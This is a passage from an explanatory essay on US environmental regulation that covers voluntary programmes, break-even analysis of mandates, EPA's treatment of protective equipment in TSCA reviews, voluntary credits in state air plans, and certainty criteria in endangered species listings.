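Many scholars conclude that voluntary programmes work well only alongside a mandate or a credible threat of one. Inaraja Vera argues instead that they are most useful where a mandate is impossible. Farmers may have enough political power to block one, or the government may have to compensate landowners if it forces them to leave land undeveloped. The choice is then between a voluntary programme and nothing. Inaraja Vera accepts that a programme achieves little if hardly anyone enrols, or if it pays people for what they would have done anyway, but sees no reason to expect the costs to exceed the benefits in general.

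Critics also worry that a voluntary programme makes a problem look solved and so prevents a better rule. Inaraja Vera replies that it can make a rule easier to adopt, because firms already used to a practice have less reason to fight a mandate. For example, the EPA ran a voluntary programme on some of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS years before it regulated them. Such cases show that a voluntary programme need not prevent a rule, but they don't show whether the rule would have come sooner without it.

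Inaraja Vera also argues that the threat of a rule can backfire. Landowners may stay out of a conservation programme because joining tells the agency what is on their land, and the agency could later use that information to impose and enforce a mandate. There is little direct evidence for this, and it includes a remark by a former president of the Texas Farm Bureau.

By contrast, most of the evidence from factories suggests that regulatory pressure encourages firms to volunteer. Khanna and Damon found that the prospect of avoiding liabilities and compliance costs gave firms a strong incentive to join the 33/50 programme. Vidovic and Khanna cite two other studies in which plants were more likely to join if inspectors had visited them often or penalised them under air pollution law. The metal finishers' programme attracted more than 250 participants in its first year, while a wastewater rule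 was pending.

Both sides could be right about different actors. US factories above a certain size already report their toxic emissions, so joining a programme reveals little that the EPA could not find out. But a landowner with a rare species may be the only person who knows about it. The threat of a rule is therefore more likely to deter people from enrolling when enrolment would give the regulator information it could not otherwise get.

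Inaraja Vera's argument for voluntary programmes without a mandate is also weaker for some practices than for others. A programme is better than nothing only if it does some good, and the pollution studies of Responsible Care suggest that one without outside checks may do none. Responsible Care is an industry programme, and Inaraja Vera's definition of voluntary regulation covers only government ones, so that evidence does not refute the argument directly. The 33/50 studies are more relevant but have mixed results, and many firms in that programme feared future regulation. Inaraja Vera also cites a 2016 agreement by carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market to fit automatic emergency braking by 2022. Officials estimated that this would take three years less than a rule. But the carmakers were negotiating with an agency that could have written one, so the case does not show what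 firms would do if no rule were possible.

The threat of a rule can also distort the count of how many people use a practice. Virginia farmers who have fenced their streams have a reason to answer the state's surveys, because each recorded fence makes the dormant rule less likely to take effect. Farmers without fences have no such reason, so the surveys may overstate adoption.

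## When not knowing adoption changes the decision

A missing or unreliable count of adopters matters only if an accurate one would change the regulator's decision. When the decision is whether to impose a mandate, it often would not, because existing adoption reduces both the mandate's benefits and its costs.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 similar firms. A safety practice prevents $50,000 of harm a year at each firm that uses it and costs the firm $30,000 a year. The regulator expects 90 percent of firms to use the practice under a mandate, which would cost $4 million a year to run. Each firm that already uses the practice reduces the mandate's annual benefit by $50,000 and its annual cost to firms by $30,000, because the firm is already preventing that harm and paying that cost.

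| Existing adoption | Firms that start because of the mandate | Harm averted | Cost to those firms | Running cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | $45m | $27m | $4m | $14m |
| 50% | 400 | $20m | $12m | $4m | $4m |
| 70% | 200 | $10m | $6m | $4m | 0 |
| 80% | 100 | $5m | $3m | $4m | −$2m |
| 90% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | $4m | −$4m |

Firms that have to change because of the mandate spend 60 cents for each dollar of harm averted. Both amounts shrink as more firms adopt the practice voluntarily, but the cost of running the mandate stays the same. If firms are similar, existing adoption can therefore change whether the mandate is worthwhile only through fixed costs like this one.

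Break-even adoption is the level of existing adoption above which a mandate costs more than it gains:

break-even adoption = use under the mandate − fixed cost ÷ (number of firms × net gain per firm)

Break-even adoption in the example is 90 percent minus 20 points, or 70 percent. If the mandate cost only $1 million a year to run, break-even adoption would be 85 percent, and few regulators would need a count to go ahead. If it cost $18 million, its benefits would not exceed its costs at any level of adoption. Paperwork for firms that already comply is a fixed cost too. If all 1,000 firms had to spend $2,000 a year proving that they comply, break-even adoption would fall from 70 to 60 percent.

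### What a count is worth

Suppose the regulator knows nothing about adoption and treats every level from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The mandate then gains $4.1 million a year on average, so the regulator should impose it. A perfect count would change that decision only if adoption were above 70 percent, which has a 30 percent chance. Dropping the mandate in those cases would save about $2.7 million a year on average, so the count is worth 30 percent of that, or $0.8 million a year. Economists call this amount the value of information, and it is the most the regulator should pay for the count.

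A rough count is enough, because the regulator only needs to know whether adoption is above or below 70 percent. Mistakes near that threshold cost little. At 75 percent adoption, for example, a mandate loses only $1 million a year.

Information is worth most when the decision is close. If the mandate cost $8.1 million a year to run, its average gain would be zero and a perfect count would be worth about $2.5 million a year. In the original example, a count would be worth nothing if the regulator knew that fewer than 60 percent of firms used the practice, because the mandate's benefits would exceed its cost at any adoption rate below that.

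Counting also takes time. A regulator that waits a year for the result gives up an average of $4.1 million to gain $0.8 million in each later year, so it needs more than five years to recover the loss. It would do better to impose the mandate immediately, have inspectors ask when each firm adopted the practice, and repeal it if most firms had adopted the practice before the mandate.

That advice assumes that the regulator can undo the decision. EPA (2024), in the third edition of its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, describes the value of waiting for information before an irreversible choice. It tells analysts to weigh that value against the expense of gathering the information and the protection lost in the meantime. If firms must buy equipment that they cannot resell, repealing the rule will not return their money, which is a reason to measure adoption first. If the harm is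 permanent, as when a species dies out, the regulator cannot undo the effects of waiting.

Permanent harm also raises the break-even adoption rate, because each year a firm goes without the practice does damage in all later years. If counting that damage doubled the harm averted per firm to $100,000, the mandate's benefits would exceed its costs at any adoption rate below 84 percent.

### When the hold-outs are different

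Firms that have not adopted a practice are rarely a random sample of the industry. They may be the most dangerous firms, and a few such firms can account for most of the hazard, as in the earlier examples. In the present example, if 80 percent of firms already use the practice, a mandate would bring in 100 more and lose $2 million a year. If the practice averted $70,000 of harm at each of those 100 firms instead of $50,000, the mandate would break even. At $100,000, it would gain $3 million.

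The hold-outs may instead be the firms with the highest costs. Suppose the cost per firm ranges evenly from zero to $60,000, so the average is still $30,000, and the firms with the lowest costs adopt first. Suppose also that the 10 percent of firms that would ignore a mandate are those with the highest costs. The adoption rate at which a mandate breaks even then falls from 70 percent to about 46 percent. At 60 percent adoption, a mandate that would have gained $2 million among similar firms loses $2.5 million, partly because it makes some firms spend more than $50,000 to avert $50,000 of harm. The regulator could avoid some of this loss by exempting firms with unusually high costs.

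The same adoption figure can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on why the remaining firms have not adopted the practice. EPA similarly warns that if firms break a rule mainly where compliance is expensive, an analyst's assumption about how many comply can change whether the rule appears worthwhile. This is less likely if compliance is unrelated to cost.

A regulator with money for only one study may learn more from visiting 50 firms that have not adopted the practice than from counting every firm that has. At 80 percent adoption, for example, an exact count would show that the mandate fails if firms are similar, but not whether firms are similar.

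### Average gain or smallest regret

Regulators who are unwilling to assume that every level of adoption is equally likely could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. An option's regret is how much less it achieves than the best option would have, given the true level of adoption.

If the regulator imposes the mandate, its regret is largest when at least 90 percent of firms already use the practice, at $4 million a year. If it does nothing, its regret is largest when no firm uses the practice, at $14 million a year. The mandate has the smaller worst-case regret, so both methods favor it here.

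Choosing by average gain and minimising the largest possible regret can lead to different decisions. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that adoption is 85 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is zero. A mandate would lose $3 million if adoption is 85 percent and gain $14 million if it is zero, an average loss of $1.3 million. A regulator choosing by average gain would therefore leave the practice voluntary. A regulator minimising regret would impose the mandate, because the $3 million lost if the mandate proves unnecessary is less than the $14 million forgone if it proves to have been needed.

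A regulator that minimises regret doesn't have to invent probabilities, but the most extreme possibility can decide the outcome, however unlikely it is, as zero adoption does in the example. If random visits had shown that at least 60 percent of firms used the practice, the greatest regret from doing nothing would be $2 million, against $4 million for the mandate, and the recommendation would reverse. A regulator that wants to minimise regret should therefore try first to rule out the extremes.

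EPA tells its analysts to present expected or most plausible outcomes and not to add their own preferences about risk, because the analysis should reflect the values of the people affected. Officials can still choose to guard against the worst case, but they have to defend that choice separately from the estimate.

### Voluntary practices in the official baseline

US agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major rules under Circular A-4, instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023. E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* reports that President Trump revoked the replacement, which had given greater weight to the benefits of rules. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) refers agencies to the 2003 text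 in the rare cases when they put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions.

When setting a baseline, agencies that follow the 2003 circular should consider how the market would evolve without the rule and how well firms comply with other rules. The baseline should therefore include voluntary practices that firms would continue without the rule. Where several baselines are reasonable and the choice matters, agencies should consider using more than one.

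EPA's guidelines cite the revoked 2023 circular, but they give similar advice on baselines and address voluntary action directly. EPA advises analysts to account for voluntary measures in the baseline and to state what they assume firms will do in future. It acknowledges that voluntary action is often hard to measure, and suggests testing how much the results depend on the assumption.

By default, EPA analysts assume full compliance with legal duties, then test other rates where there is evidence for them. EPA has no equivalent default for voluntary practices. For a 2008 rule on lead paint in renovation work, however, EPA assumed 75 percent compliance, based on the construction industry's record with earlier workplace safety rules. If the example's mandate also achieved 75 percent use instead of 90, break-even adoption would fall to 55 percent.

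When one figure is missing, EPA recommends break-even analysis, which means finding the value at which net benefits change sign and judging whether the true value is likely above or below it. A regulator without an adoption count can do this with the formula above. EPA notes that the method works best when only one value is missing. If the regulator also doesn't know the harm averted per firm, it gets a range of break-even points instead of one.

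The baseline is also a forecast, as Whittington stresses in a paper on the 2023 circular. Whittington thought the circular left agencies too free to choose their own assumptions about, for example, economic growth and technological innovation. Adoption can change just as much. Suppose 50 percent of firms use the practice today and the share would rise by five percentage points a year without a mandate. The mandate would produce a gain of $4 million in its first year, but it would stop producing gains in the fifth and have a net loss of $4 million over ten years. An analyst who assumed that adoption would stay at 50 percent would have forecast a ten-year gain of $40 million.

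The baseline is also harder to set when some firms would abandon a practice once the threat of a rule had gone. If 80 percent use the practice now but only 50 percent would continue without that threat, the mandate loses $2 million a year measured against an 80 percent baseline but gains $4 million against a 50 percent one. The 50 percent baseline is right because the baseline should describe the world without the rule. EPA recognises that a new rule can affect participation in programmes that firms joined because of the threat of regulation, and warns that analysts may struggle to tell early compliance with an expected rule from voluntary action.

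An agency that repeals a rule faces a similar question, because some firms may keep up the practice anyway. If they do, both the savings and the added harm are smaller than if every firm stopped. When EPA narrowed the definition of federally protected waters in 2019, it did not know how many states would keep the older, wider standard, so it used several baselines. More recently, according to Milford (2026), EPA has estimated industry's savings from weakening some air pollution rules without estimating the health benefits lost. The savings alone are not enough to calculate a break-even point.

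### Whether workers wear respirators

A wrong guess about adoption partly cancels out in a cost-benefit analysis because it affects both costs and benefits. It does not cancel out in the first stage of EPA's reviews under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals. In that stage, EPA must decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", without considering costs. It chooses restrictions only if it finds such a risk. If EPA assumes that nobody uses a protection, the estimated risk rises and nothing offsets the increase.

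For methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers, the number of workers who wear respirators can determine how many are exposed above EPA's limit. EPA limits short exposures to 16 parts per million, while OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, allows 125. Suppose the air in a workshop briefly reaches 60 parts per million. OSHA's short-exposure limit would not require respirators at that level, so wearing them would be voluntary. If a respirator lets through a tenth of the vapour, workers who wear one breathe 6 parts per million, well under EPA's limit, and the rest breathe nearly four times the limit.

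EPA has changed its assumption about protective equipment with each recent change of administration. *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2025) explains that in EPA's first ten evaluations after Congress amended the law in 2016, the agency assumed for many uses that workers wore suitable equipment and got its full rated protection. It relied on public comments indicating that employers provided equipment and followed safety standards. In June 2021 the agency announced that it would revisit decisions based on this assumption and instead consider equipment when choosing restrictions.

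A May 2024 rule made the change binding. EPA had to consider workers whose protective equipment was missing or ineffective, and could not count any reduction in exposure from "assumed use" of equipment. Where nobody has measured use, this amounts to assuming that nobody follows the practice (a zero-adoption assumption).

Unions and industry both challenged the rule. Mondaq's *EPA Argues For Remand Of Final Rule Amending Risk Evaluation Framework* reports that the unions disputed EPA's authority to consider protective equipment at all when evaluating risks to workers. Industry groups argued that EPA reached faulty conclusions about exposure by ignoring compliance with equipment requirements.

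One argument for leaving protective equipment out of a risk assessment is that some workers lack it. In 2024, EPA reasoned that OSHA's standards do not cover all workers, that some employers break them, and that equipment may not fit or may be too weak for the chemical. The law also requires EPA to look for unreasonable risk to groups that are especially exposed, and a high average rate of respirator use does not rule out that risk. If half the workers in the example wore respirators, average exposure would be 33 parts per million, but no worker would breathe that amount.

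Critics of EPA's original approach also argued that it confused evaluating a risk with managing it. If EPA counts voluntary respirators and finds no unreasonable risk, it cannot go on to require respirators under this part of the law. An employer could then stop providing them, because the finding would have prevented a rule that might have kept them in use. UCSF PRHE (2025), a reproductive health research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, asked EPA to prohibit any consideration of protective equipment in the evaluations.

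The case for counting protective equipment is that the law requires EPA to use reasonably available information, including information about how intensely people are exposed. An evaluation that ignores respirators may overstate exposure in workplaces where people wear them, and it can lead to harsh restrictions, although EPA could still consider equipment when it writes them. The 2024 methylene chloride rule phased out all but 13 uses of the solvent.

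In September 2025 EPA proposed to drop the 2024 wording, which it said appeared biased towards evidence that employers break the rules. Under the proposed text, EPA would "take into account reasonably available information" on protective equipment and other workplace controls, whether it showed good use or bad. While the 2024 rule remained in force, EPA continued to leave equipment out of its risk findings. Mondaq's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation For 1,3-Butadiene* describes a December 2025 evaluation that found significant risks to workers in 11 of 30 uses of the chemical, which goes into synthetic rubber. EPA noted that those findings did not reflect protective equipment, which might reduce the risk.

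On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out both the methylene chloride rule and the risk finding behind it in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the judges held that EPA broke the law by assuming that workers do not use equipment properly. They called equipment use "plainly a critical 'condition' or 'circumstance'" of using the solvent. They also held that the law does not authorise a precautionary approach.

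EPA's assumption that workers used protective equipment adequately probably did not change its findings for most uses of methylene chloride. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* notes that EPA's 2020 evaluation made this assumption and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of 53 uses. Dropping it could have changed the finding for six uses at most. The assumption could matter much more for chemicals whose risks are close to the limit.

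EPA sent a final version of its new procedures to the White House for review on November 4, 2026. The Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reported later that month that the review was still under way. The 2025 proposal would require EPA to use the information it has, but does not specify what to assume about respirators when it has none.

Employers will probably supply much of the information. Bergeson (2026) concludes in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA cannot dismiss information in its records without a robust justification, which gives companies a reason to submit evidence of good practice. As with Virginia's farm surveys, EPA could end up with detailed records from careful workplaces and almost nothing from others, and it would still have to decide how much those records reveal about the rest.

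## Discounts, caps and backstops in air pollution plans

In its chemical reviews, EPA has alternated between counting protective equipment almost in full and not counting it at all. Its air pollution staff instead let a state count part of what a voluntary measure is expected to achieve and require the state to make up any shortfall.

The credit goes into a state implementation plan, in which a state sets out how areas with unhealthy air will meet national standards by a legal deadline. Once EPA approves the plan, the agency and private citizens can sue to enforce its commitments.

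### Which tests a voluntary measure can relax

A state ordinarily has to pass four tests before it can count a cut in emissions. EPA's *Incorporating Emerging and Voluntary Measures in a State Implementation Plan (SIP)* (2004) relaxes two of them:

| Test | What the state must ordinarily show | Relaxed for |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | The plan does not already count the cut toward the same requirement | Neither kind of measure |
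| Enforceable | Regulators can check what each polluter did and penalise violations | Voluntary measures |
| Quantifiable | Someone can measure the cut reliably, and others can repeat the measurement | Emerging measures |
| Permanent | The cut lasts as long as the state takes credit for it | Neither kind of measure |

Asking people not to use high-emitting paints on smoggy days is a voluntary measure. A measure is emerging if its effect is harder to estimate than usual, such as planting trees to cool city streets and so slow ozone formation. Some measures are both voluntary and emerging.

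EPA relaxes the enforcement test for voluntary measures by holding the state responsible instead of the polluter. A household that paints on a smoggy day breaks no rule, but the state has promised to cut emissions by a certain number of tons, and EPA or a citizens' group can sue if the state neither achieves those cuts nor makes up the shortfall.

### The 2004 policy step by step

For an emerging measure, state officials first estimate how many sources will take part and document how they made the estimate. If the sources are much alike, they multiply that number by the emission cut expected from each. If not, they add up the expected cuts source by source. This is the same calculation as the protection formula, and it needs an adoption figure.

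Officials then apply a discount if the science is unsettled or they are unsure how the measure will be carried out. EPA assumes a 20 percent discount and expects a larger one where the uncertainty is greater. A voluntary programme whose take-up has only been guessed would probably also count as an emerging measure, and so be discounted.

Next comes the cap. Voluntary and emerging measures together may supply no more than 6 percent of the cuts that the area still needs after counting all the rules already adopted. The limit is presumptive, so EPA can approve more if the state makes a clear and convincing case. EPA's own example has a gap of 300 tons a day. Suppose the state in that example forecasts 30 tons a day from a voluntary programme:

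| Step | Tons per day |
|---|---|
| Expected emissions in the deadline year under existing rules | 700 |
| Emissions at which the area would meet the standard | 400 |
| Gap | 300 |
| Cap (6 percent of the gap) | 18 |
| Forecast cut from the voluntary programme | 30 |
| Forecast after the 20 percent discount | 24 |
| Credit | 18 |
| Cuts the state must find elsewhere | 282 |

The programme could fall 40 percent short of its forecast and still deliver the 18 tons the state owes. If the state had forecast 10 tons, the cap would not have mattered, because the credit would have been only 8 tons. A shortfall of more than 20 percent would then have put the state in default. The cap therefore adds a margin of safety only for forecasts above 22.5 tons.

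The backstop begins with an evaluation, which the state commits to finish within 18 months of starting a measure. This allows a year to run the measure and six months to analyse the results. After that, the state must evaluate and report at least every three years. EPA suggests using store inventory records to evaluate a campaign about paint sales, and consumer surveys or statistical sampling for other programmes.

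A state that finds a shortfall in emission cuts has one year to fix it, or two if the fix requires a new rule. It can make up the shortfall with enforceable cuts from other sources or show that the area no longer needs the missing cuts. If the area's legal deadline for clean air comes sooner, that deadline applies, and a state that misses it may face federal sanctions.

EPA also rules out voluntary measures where one source or a small group of sources strongly affects the pollution problem, as is usual with lead and sulphur dioxide. Those sources need limits that regulators can enforce directly.

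### How the limits changed

EPA's first limit, for cars and other mobile sources, was 3 percent. Wilson (1997) explained in *Guidance on Incorporating Voluntary Mobile Source Emission Reduction Programs*, a memorandum to EPA's regional offices, that the agency set the limit because these measures were new and it had little experience estimating their effects. EPA had found that the programmes it examined could generally each cut emissions by a fraction of a ton a day, so the limit left room for many of them.

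The 1997 guidance has no standard discount. States must adjust for uncertainty about whether the organisers will carry out the programme fully and whether people will respond. In one example, a power company offers vouchers for electric lawnmowers to customers who bring in petrol ones. The state forecasts that 2,000 mowers will be replaced, the company counts 2,000, and EPA confirms the credit. The count of replaced mowers is reliable, but some of those customers may have been about to buy an electric mower anyway.

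EPA's *Stationary Sources* (2001) extended the 3 percent limit to factories and other fixed sources, and the 2004 policy raised their limit to 6 percent. *Guidance on Incorporating Bundled Measures in a State Implementation Plan* (Page and Oge, 2005) added the 3 and 6 percent limits together, so a plan can draw up to 9 percent from a bundle of small measures. EPA judges the bundle by its total, so measures that do better than forecast can offset those that do worse. EPA again starts from a 20 percent discount.

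EPA reissued the mobile-source guidance in May 2023. The agency's web page *General Guidance on Innovative and Voluntary Air Pollution Control Strategies*, last updated in October 2025, lists it alongside the 2005 document on bundles. Before the reissue, EPA had already loosened the cap in practice. In 2018 guidance on diesel engines, it agreed to let states exceed 3 percent if the limit got in the way of effective measures.

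### Dallas–Fort Worth

In 2005 EPA approved a set of voluntary transport programmes for the Dallas–Fort Worth area, which was breaking the ozone standard. EPA's *Approval and Promulgation of Air Quality Implementation Plans; Texas* (2005) lists the expected cuts in nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. Employers' schemes to reduce commuting were to cut 0.53 tons a day, retiring old vehicles 0.77, and cleaner locomotives anywhere from zero to 3. The expected total for the set was 1.63 to 4.63 tons a day, with most of the uncertainty coming from the locomotives.

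The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that nobody could enforce the measures against polluters and that the public could not tell whether they were working. EPA conceded that it could not have approved the measures on their own. It relied on Texas's promise to check the results and make up any shortfall, and the state had lined up improvements to traffic signals and freeways for that purpose. EPA also pointed out that vehicle inspection programmes work similarly, since federal law obliges the state to run them but is not enforced against individual drivers. In 2003 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had accepted EPA's reasoning in another Texas case.

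There was little evidence that the programmes were cutting pollution. Texas had submitted them in 2000, but the 2005 approval contains only forecasts and no measured cuts. When the objectors raised the state's own doubts about the savings, EPA replied that the regional planning body had reported no problems to the state, so the state saw no shortfall to make up. A backstop triggered only by such reports is weak because the people expected to make them have little reason to do so.

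### Farm equipment in the San Joaquin Valley

The largest departure from the cap came in California's San Joaquin Valley, where the state pays farmers to scrap old diesel equipment and buy cleaner machines. In a final rule in the Federal Register (2021), EPA credited these grants with cutting nitrogen oxides by 4.83 tons a day and fine particles by 0.24 tons a day by 2024. Those amounts were 14.2 and 10.9 percent of the cuts the Valley still needed, compared with a presumptive limit of 3 percent.

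EPA justified the excess by the Valley's difficult geography, the strict rules California had already adopted there, and two decades of experience with the older of the two grant programmes. It also noted that the state can enforce its contracts with farmers who take the money. Applying is voluntary, but the contracts make the measure firmer than a public appeal.

The backstop was also stricter. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) had to report each year which machines it was counting and give project records to anyone who asked. If EPA found by August 2022 that the 2024 cuts were not on track, CARB had to adopt substitute measures by September 2023 rather than wait for a later evaluation.

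Earthjustice, an environmental law group, called the Valley's many incentive schemes "an accounting shell game" in which the state might count the same cuts more than once. EPA answered that the cuts only had to be surplus to the air plan in question. Its 2004 policy had recommended that voluntary cuts also be surplus to state air programmes outside the plan, but EPA noted that its guidance is not binding. EPA's answer made the surplus test, which the policy had left in place, easier to pass.

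Whether reductions are surplus also depends on what farmers would have done without a grant. EPA checked that CARB's baseline included only the normal replacement of machines. In CARB's model, the largest farms keep equipment for about 10 years and the smallest for up to 40 or 50, so a grant probably brings replacement forward by many more years on a small farm than on a large one.

EPA postponed its decision on similar grants from the US Department of Agriculture. Earthjustice had objected that CARB could get only anonymised reports and samples of the paperwork for them. CARB's *2024 Annual Demonstration Report* (2025) gives the later results for nitrogen oxides in 2024:

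| Source of the grants | Cut forecast (tons per day) | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| State programmes (credited) | 4.83 | 5.01 |
| Department of Agriculture (decision postponed) | 1.07 | 0.56 |
| Total | 5.90 | 5.57 |

The state programmes did slightly better than promised, mainly because the money paid for more machines than expected. Their 5.01 tons was calculated from the machines replaced, not measured in the air. The department's staff spent two years checking how much farmers with federal grants used their equipment and found that reported use had been about 49 percent too high. The estimate for those grants fell by nearly half. If EPA had credited both parts, the surplus from the state programmes would have covered only about a third of the missing federal tons.

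Checking the hours of use exposed the error in the federal forecast. A 20 percent discount would have cut the forecast only to 0.86 tons, still more than 50 percent above the latest estimate. A 3 percent cap would not have lowered it further, because 3 percent of the Valley's gap is 1.02 tons.

### What the courts have made of the promises

Courts have accepted a state's promise in place of rules on polluters, but they have looked harder at whether the state can keep it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Medical Advocates for Healthy v. Usepa* (2022), health and environmental groups challenged EPA's 2020 approval of the Valley's wider plan for fine particles. That plan relied on the state's commitment to cut emissions by certain tonnages through measures it could choose later, many of which depended on grants.

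The judges agreed that the commitments were enforceable but threw out EPA's finding that California could meet them. CARB's own figures showed a possible funding gap of $2.6 billion, which could leave the Valley about 7 percent short of the nitrogen oxide cuts it needed and 8 percent short of the fine particle cuts. EPA had replied that the gap might turn out smaller or that other measures might appear, which the court called speculative.

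The Clean Air Act also requires contingency measures, backup rules for areas that miss their targets. These can be weakened too. In *Association of Irritated Residents v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected EPA's approval of a San Joaquin Valley ozone plan whose single contingency measure offered a far smaller cut than EPA had previously called for. EPA had not acknowledged that it was changing its position. According to Earthjustice's *EPA Must Re-Evaluate Clean Air Requirements in California’s San Joaquin Valley*, the court ruled against EPA again in August 2026 and stressed that backup measures must be meaningful.

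In that 2026 opinion, the Ninth Circuit noted that the Valley has repeatedly failed to meet federal air standards. The farm grants met their own target, but they were a small part of a plan that depended on much larger cuts elsewhere.

A state can avoid forecasting by claiming credit only after the cuts have happened. In a July proposal about an older fine-particle standard, EPA (2024) offered to credit the Valley's incentive programmes with cuts already shown to have occurred in 2023. This credit needs no discount for uncertain take-up, though it still depends on honest records. It comes too late to help a state show in advance that its plan will work.

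### The 80 percent assumption for mandatory rules

EPA has discounted mandatory rules too. For the emissions inventories behind the ozone plans of the early 1990s, it told states to assume that a rule achieves 80 percent of its intended cut, unless they had evidence for another figure. EPA calls this percentage rule effectiveness. The discount allows for equipment that breaks down and firms that do not comply. Suppose a rule requires factories that emit 100 tons to install controls that remove 90 percent. At 80 percent effectiveness, the rule removes 72 tons, leaving 28 tons instead of 10.

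The discount for rule effectiveness is the same size as the 20 percent discount for emerging measures, so the discount alone does not treat volunteers as less reliable than firms under a legal duty. But rule effectiveness covers everyone the rule binds, whereas a state discounts a voluntary programme after leaving out the people it expects not to take part. The voluntary discount therefore has to cover only mistakes in that forecast, which can be large when nobody has counted participants before.

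### What the cap protects against

The discount allows for forecasts that tend to be too high, and the backstop corrects a shortfall once someone finds it. The cap limits excess emissions until the backstop takes effect. With an evaluation after 18 months and two more years to adopt a new rule, an area could go three and a half years without the promised cuts. In the 300-ton example, if every voluntary measure failed completely, emissions would be 418 tons a day instead of 400. Without a cap, a state could have relied on voluntary measures for all 300 tons, and the same failure would have left emissions at 700 tons a day.

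The cap also makes it harder for officials who would rather not regulate local businesses to promise voluntary cuts and leave their successors to deal with the shortfall. They still have to find at least 94 percent of the missing cuts by other means.

The cap is a poor guide to which programmes deserve credit, because it depends on the size of the gap rather than the quality of the evidence. A programme with a discounted forecast of 8 tons would earn full credit in an area with a 300-ton gap but only 3 tons in an area with a 50-ton gap. Applied strictly in the San Joaquin Valley, the 3 percent limit would have excluded 3.8 of the 4.83 tons from the state grants, which had the better records.

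The size of the cap has no clear empirical basis. In the Dallas case, the Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the existence of a limit showed that the measures were unsound. EPA answered that it had set 3 percent "as a policy matter" because it lacked experience, and that it would reassess after several years. The 2004 policy justifies a limit on the grounds that the measures are untested, but includes no calculation supporting 6 percent. EPA was still citing the 3 percent figure for mobile sources in 2021, 24 years after adopting it.

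The courts have not set a numerical limit either. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility-Los Angeles v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015), the Ninth Circuit accepted state commitments for about 10 percent of the needed cuts, partly because that was roughly within the range EPA had accepted before. In 2022 it accepted 17 to 31 percent for the Valley because the challengers could not identify any law that set a lower limit.

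EPA could replace these round numbers with measured ones, since every state that claims voluntary credit has to compare its forecast with the result. If one type of programme usually delivered half of what states forecast, as the federal farm grants did, its discount should be about 50 percent. Programmes with a long record of meeting their forecasts could have a smaller discount and a higher cap. The comparison would be useful only if states checked actual use, as the Department of Agriculture's staff did. The federal grants would have looked almost exactly on target if staff had counted only the machines bought.

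## Certainty tests in endangered species decisions

A state with a doubtful air pollution measure can claim part of the forecast emissions cut and find the rest elsewhere. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has only three options when it decides whether a species needs legal protection: list it as endangered, list it as threatened (which allows looser restrictions), or leave it unlisted. If landowners and companies have promised to protect the species voluntarily, the Service has to decide whether those promises make listing unnecessary.

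Under the Endangered Species Act, a species is endangered if it is in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range, and threatened if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The Service must base listing decisions solely on the best scientific and commercial data, so it cannot consider costs to industry. The Act also requires it to take account of state efforts to protect the species, but does not specify how much weight to give a new or planned effort.

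In Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Daley (1998), a federal court in Oregon overturned a decision not to list a population of coho salmon, because the federal fisheries agency had relied on state measures that were still planned or were voluntary. The judge reasoned that voluntary measures are as speculative as planned ones because nobody can enforce them.

### The fifteen criteria

Five years later the Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service took a more permissive view in a joint policy (Federal Register, 2003). They read the Act as requiring them to consider future actions, helpful or harmful, that are sufficiently certain to happen. The policy covers efforts that are written into an agreement or plan but have not started or have not yet shown results. Officials judge older efforts on their record.

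Nine criteria help officials judge whether people will carry out the effort:

1. The plan identifies who will do the work and with what staff and money.
2. It describes their legal authority and their commitment to proceed.
3. Legal procedures, such as environmental review, do not stand in the way.
4. The parties are highly likely to get the permits and landowner permissions they need.
5. The plan identifies the type and level of voluntary participation it needs, and the parties are highly likely to get it.
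6. The necessary laws and regulations are in place.
7. The parties are highly likely to get the money.
8. There is a schedule with completion dates.
9. All the parties have approved the plan.

Six more help them judge whether the effort will work:

1. The plan describes the threats to the species and how the effort reduces them.
2. It sets objectives in stages, with dates.
3. It sets out the necessary steps in detail.
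4. It has measurable, scientifically valid standards of success.
5. It provides for monitoring and reporting.
6. The parties will adjust the work as they learn.

For voluntary practices, the fifth criterion in the first list matters most. Officials need a figure for the participation required and a reason to expect it, such as an explanation of how the incentives will attract enough landowners. The policy calls for "a high level of certainty" but does not define "high" numerically or specify how much conservation a species needs.

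One of the policy's examples is a state programme that helps pay for fences to keep livestock away from streams. If the programme had started but had no record of results, officials would look at how many landowners had joined or how many miles of stream they had fenced, the length of their commitment, and whether the fences reduced the threat. Virginia could give only a partial count of landowners or miles, because its records miss many fences that landowners paid for themselves.

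If a voluntary plan is part of the Service's reason for not listing a species, the Service must track the plan. It must reconsider the species' status if the parties fall behind schedule, miss their objectives or fail to respond to a worsening threat.

### Why certainty instead of a discount

A discount adjusts for an effort's expected shortfall, but not for the risk of complete failure. Suppose a species will survive only if at least half its habitat is protected. One plan is sure to protect 60 percent. Another has a 75 percent chance of protecting 80 percent and a 25 percent chance of protecting nothing. Both protect 60 percent on average, so a regulator who discounted for expected shortfalls would treat them alike, even though the second has a 25 percent chance of losing the species. Averages work better for smog because a state can make up a shortfall in this year's emissions cuts later.

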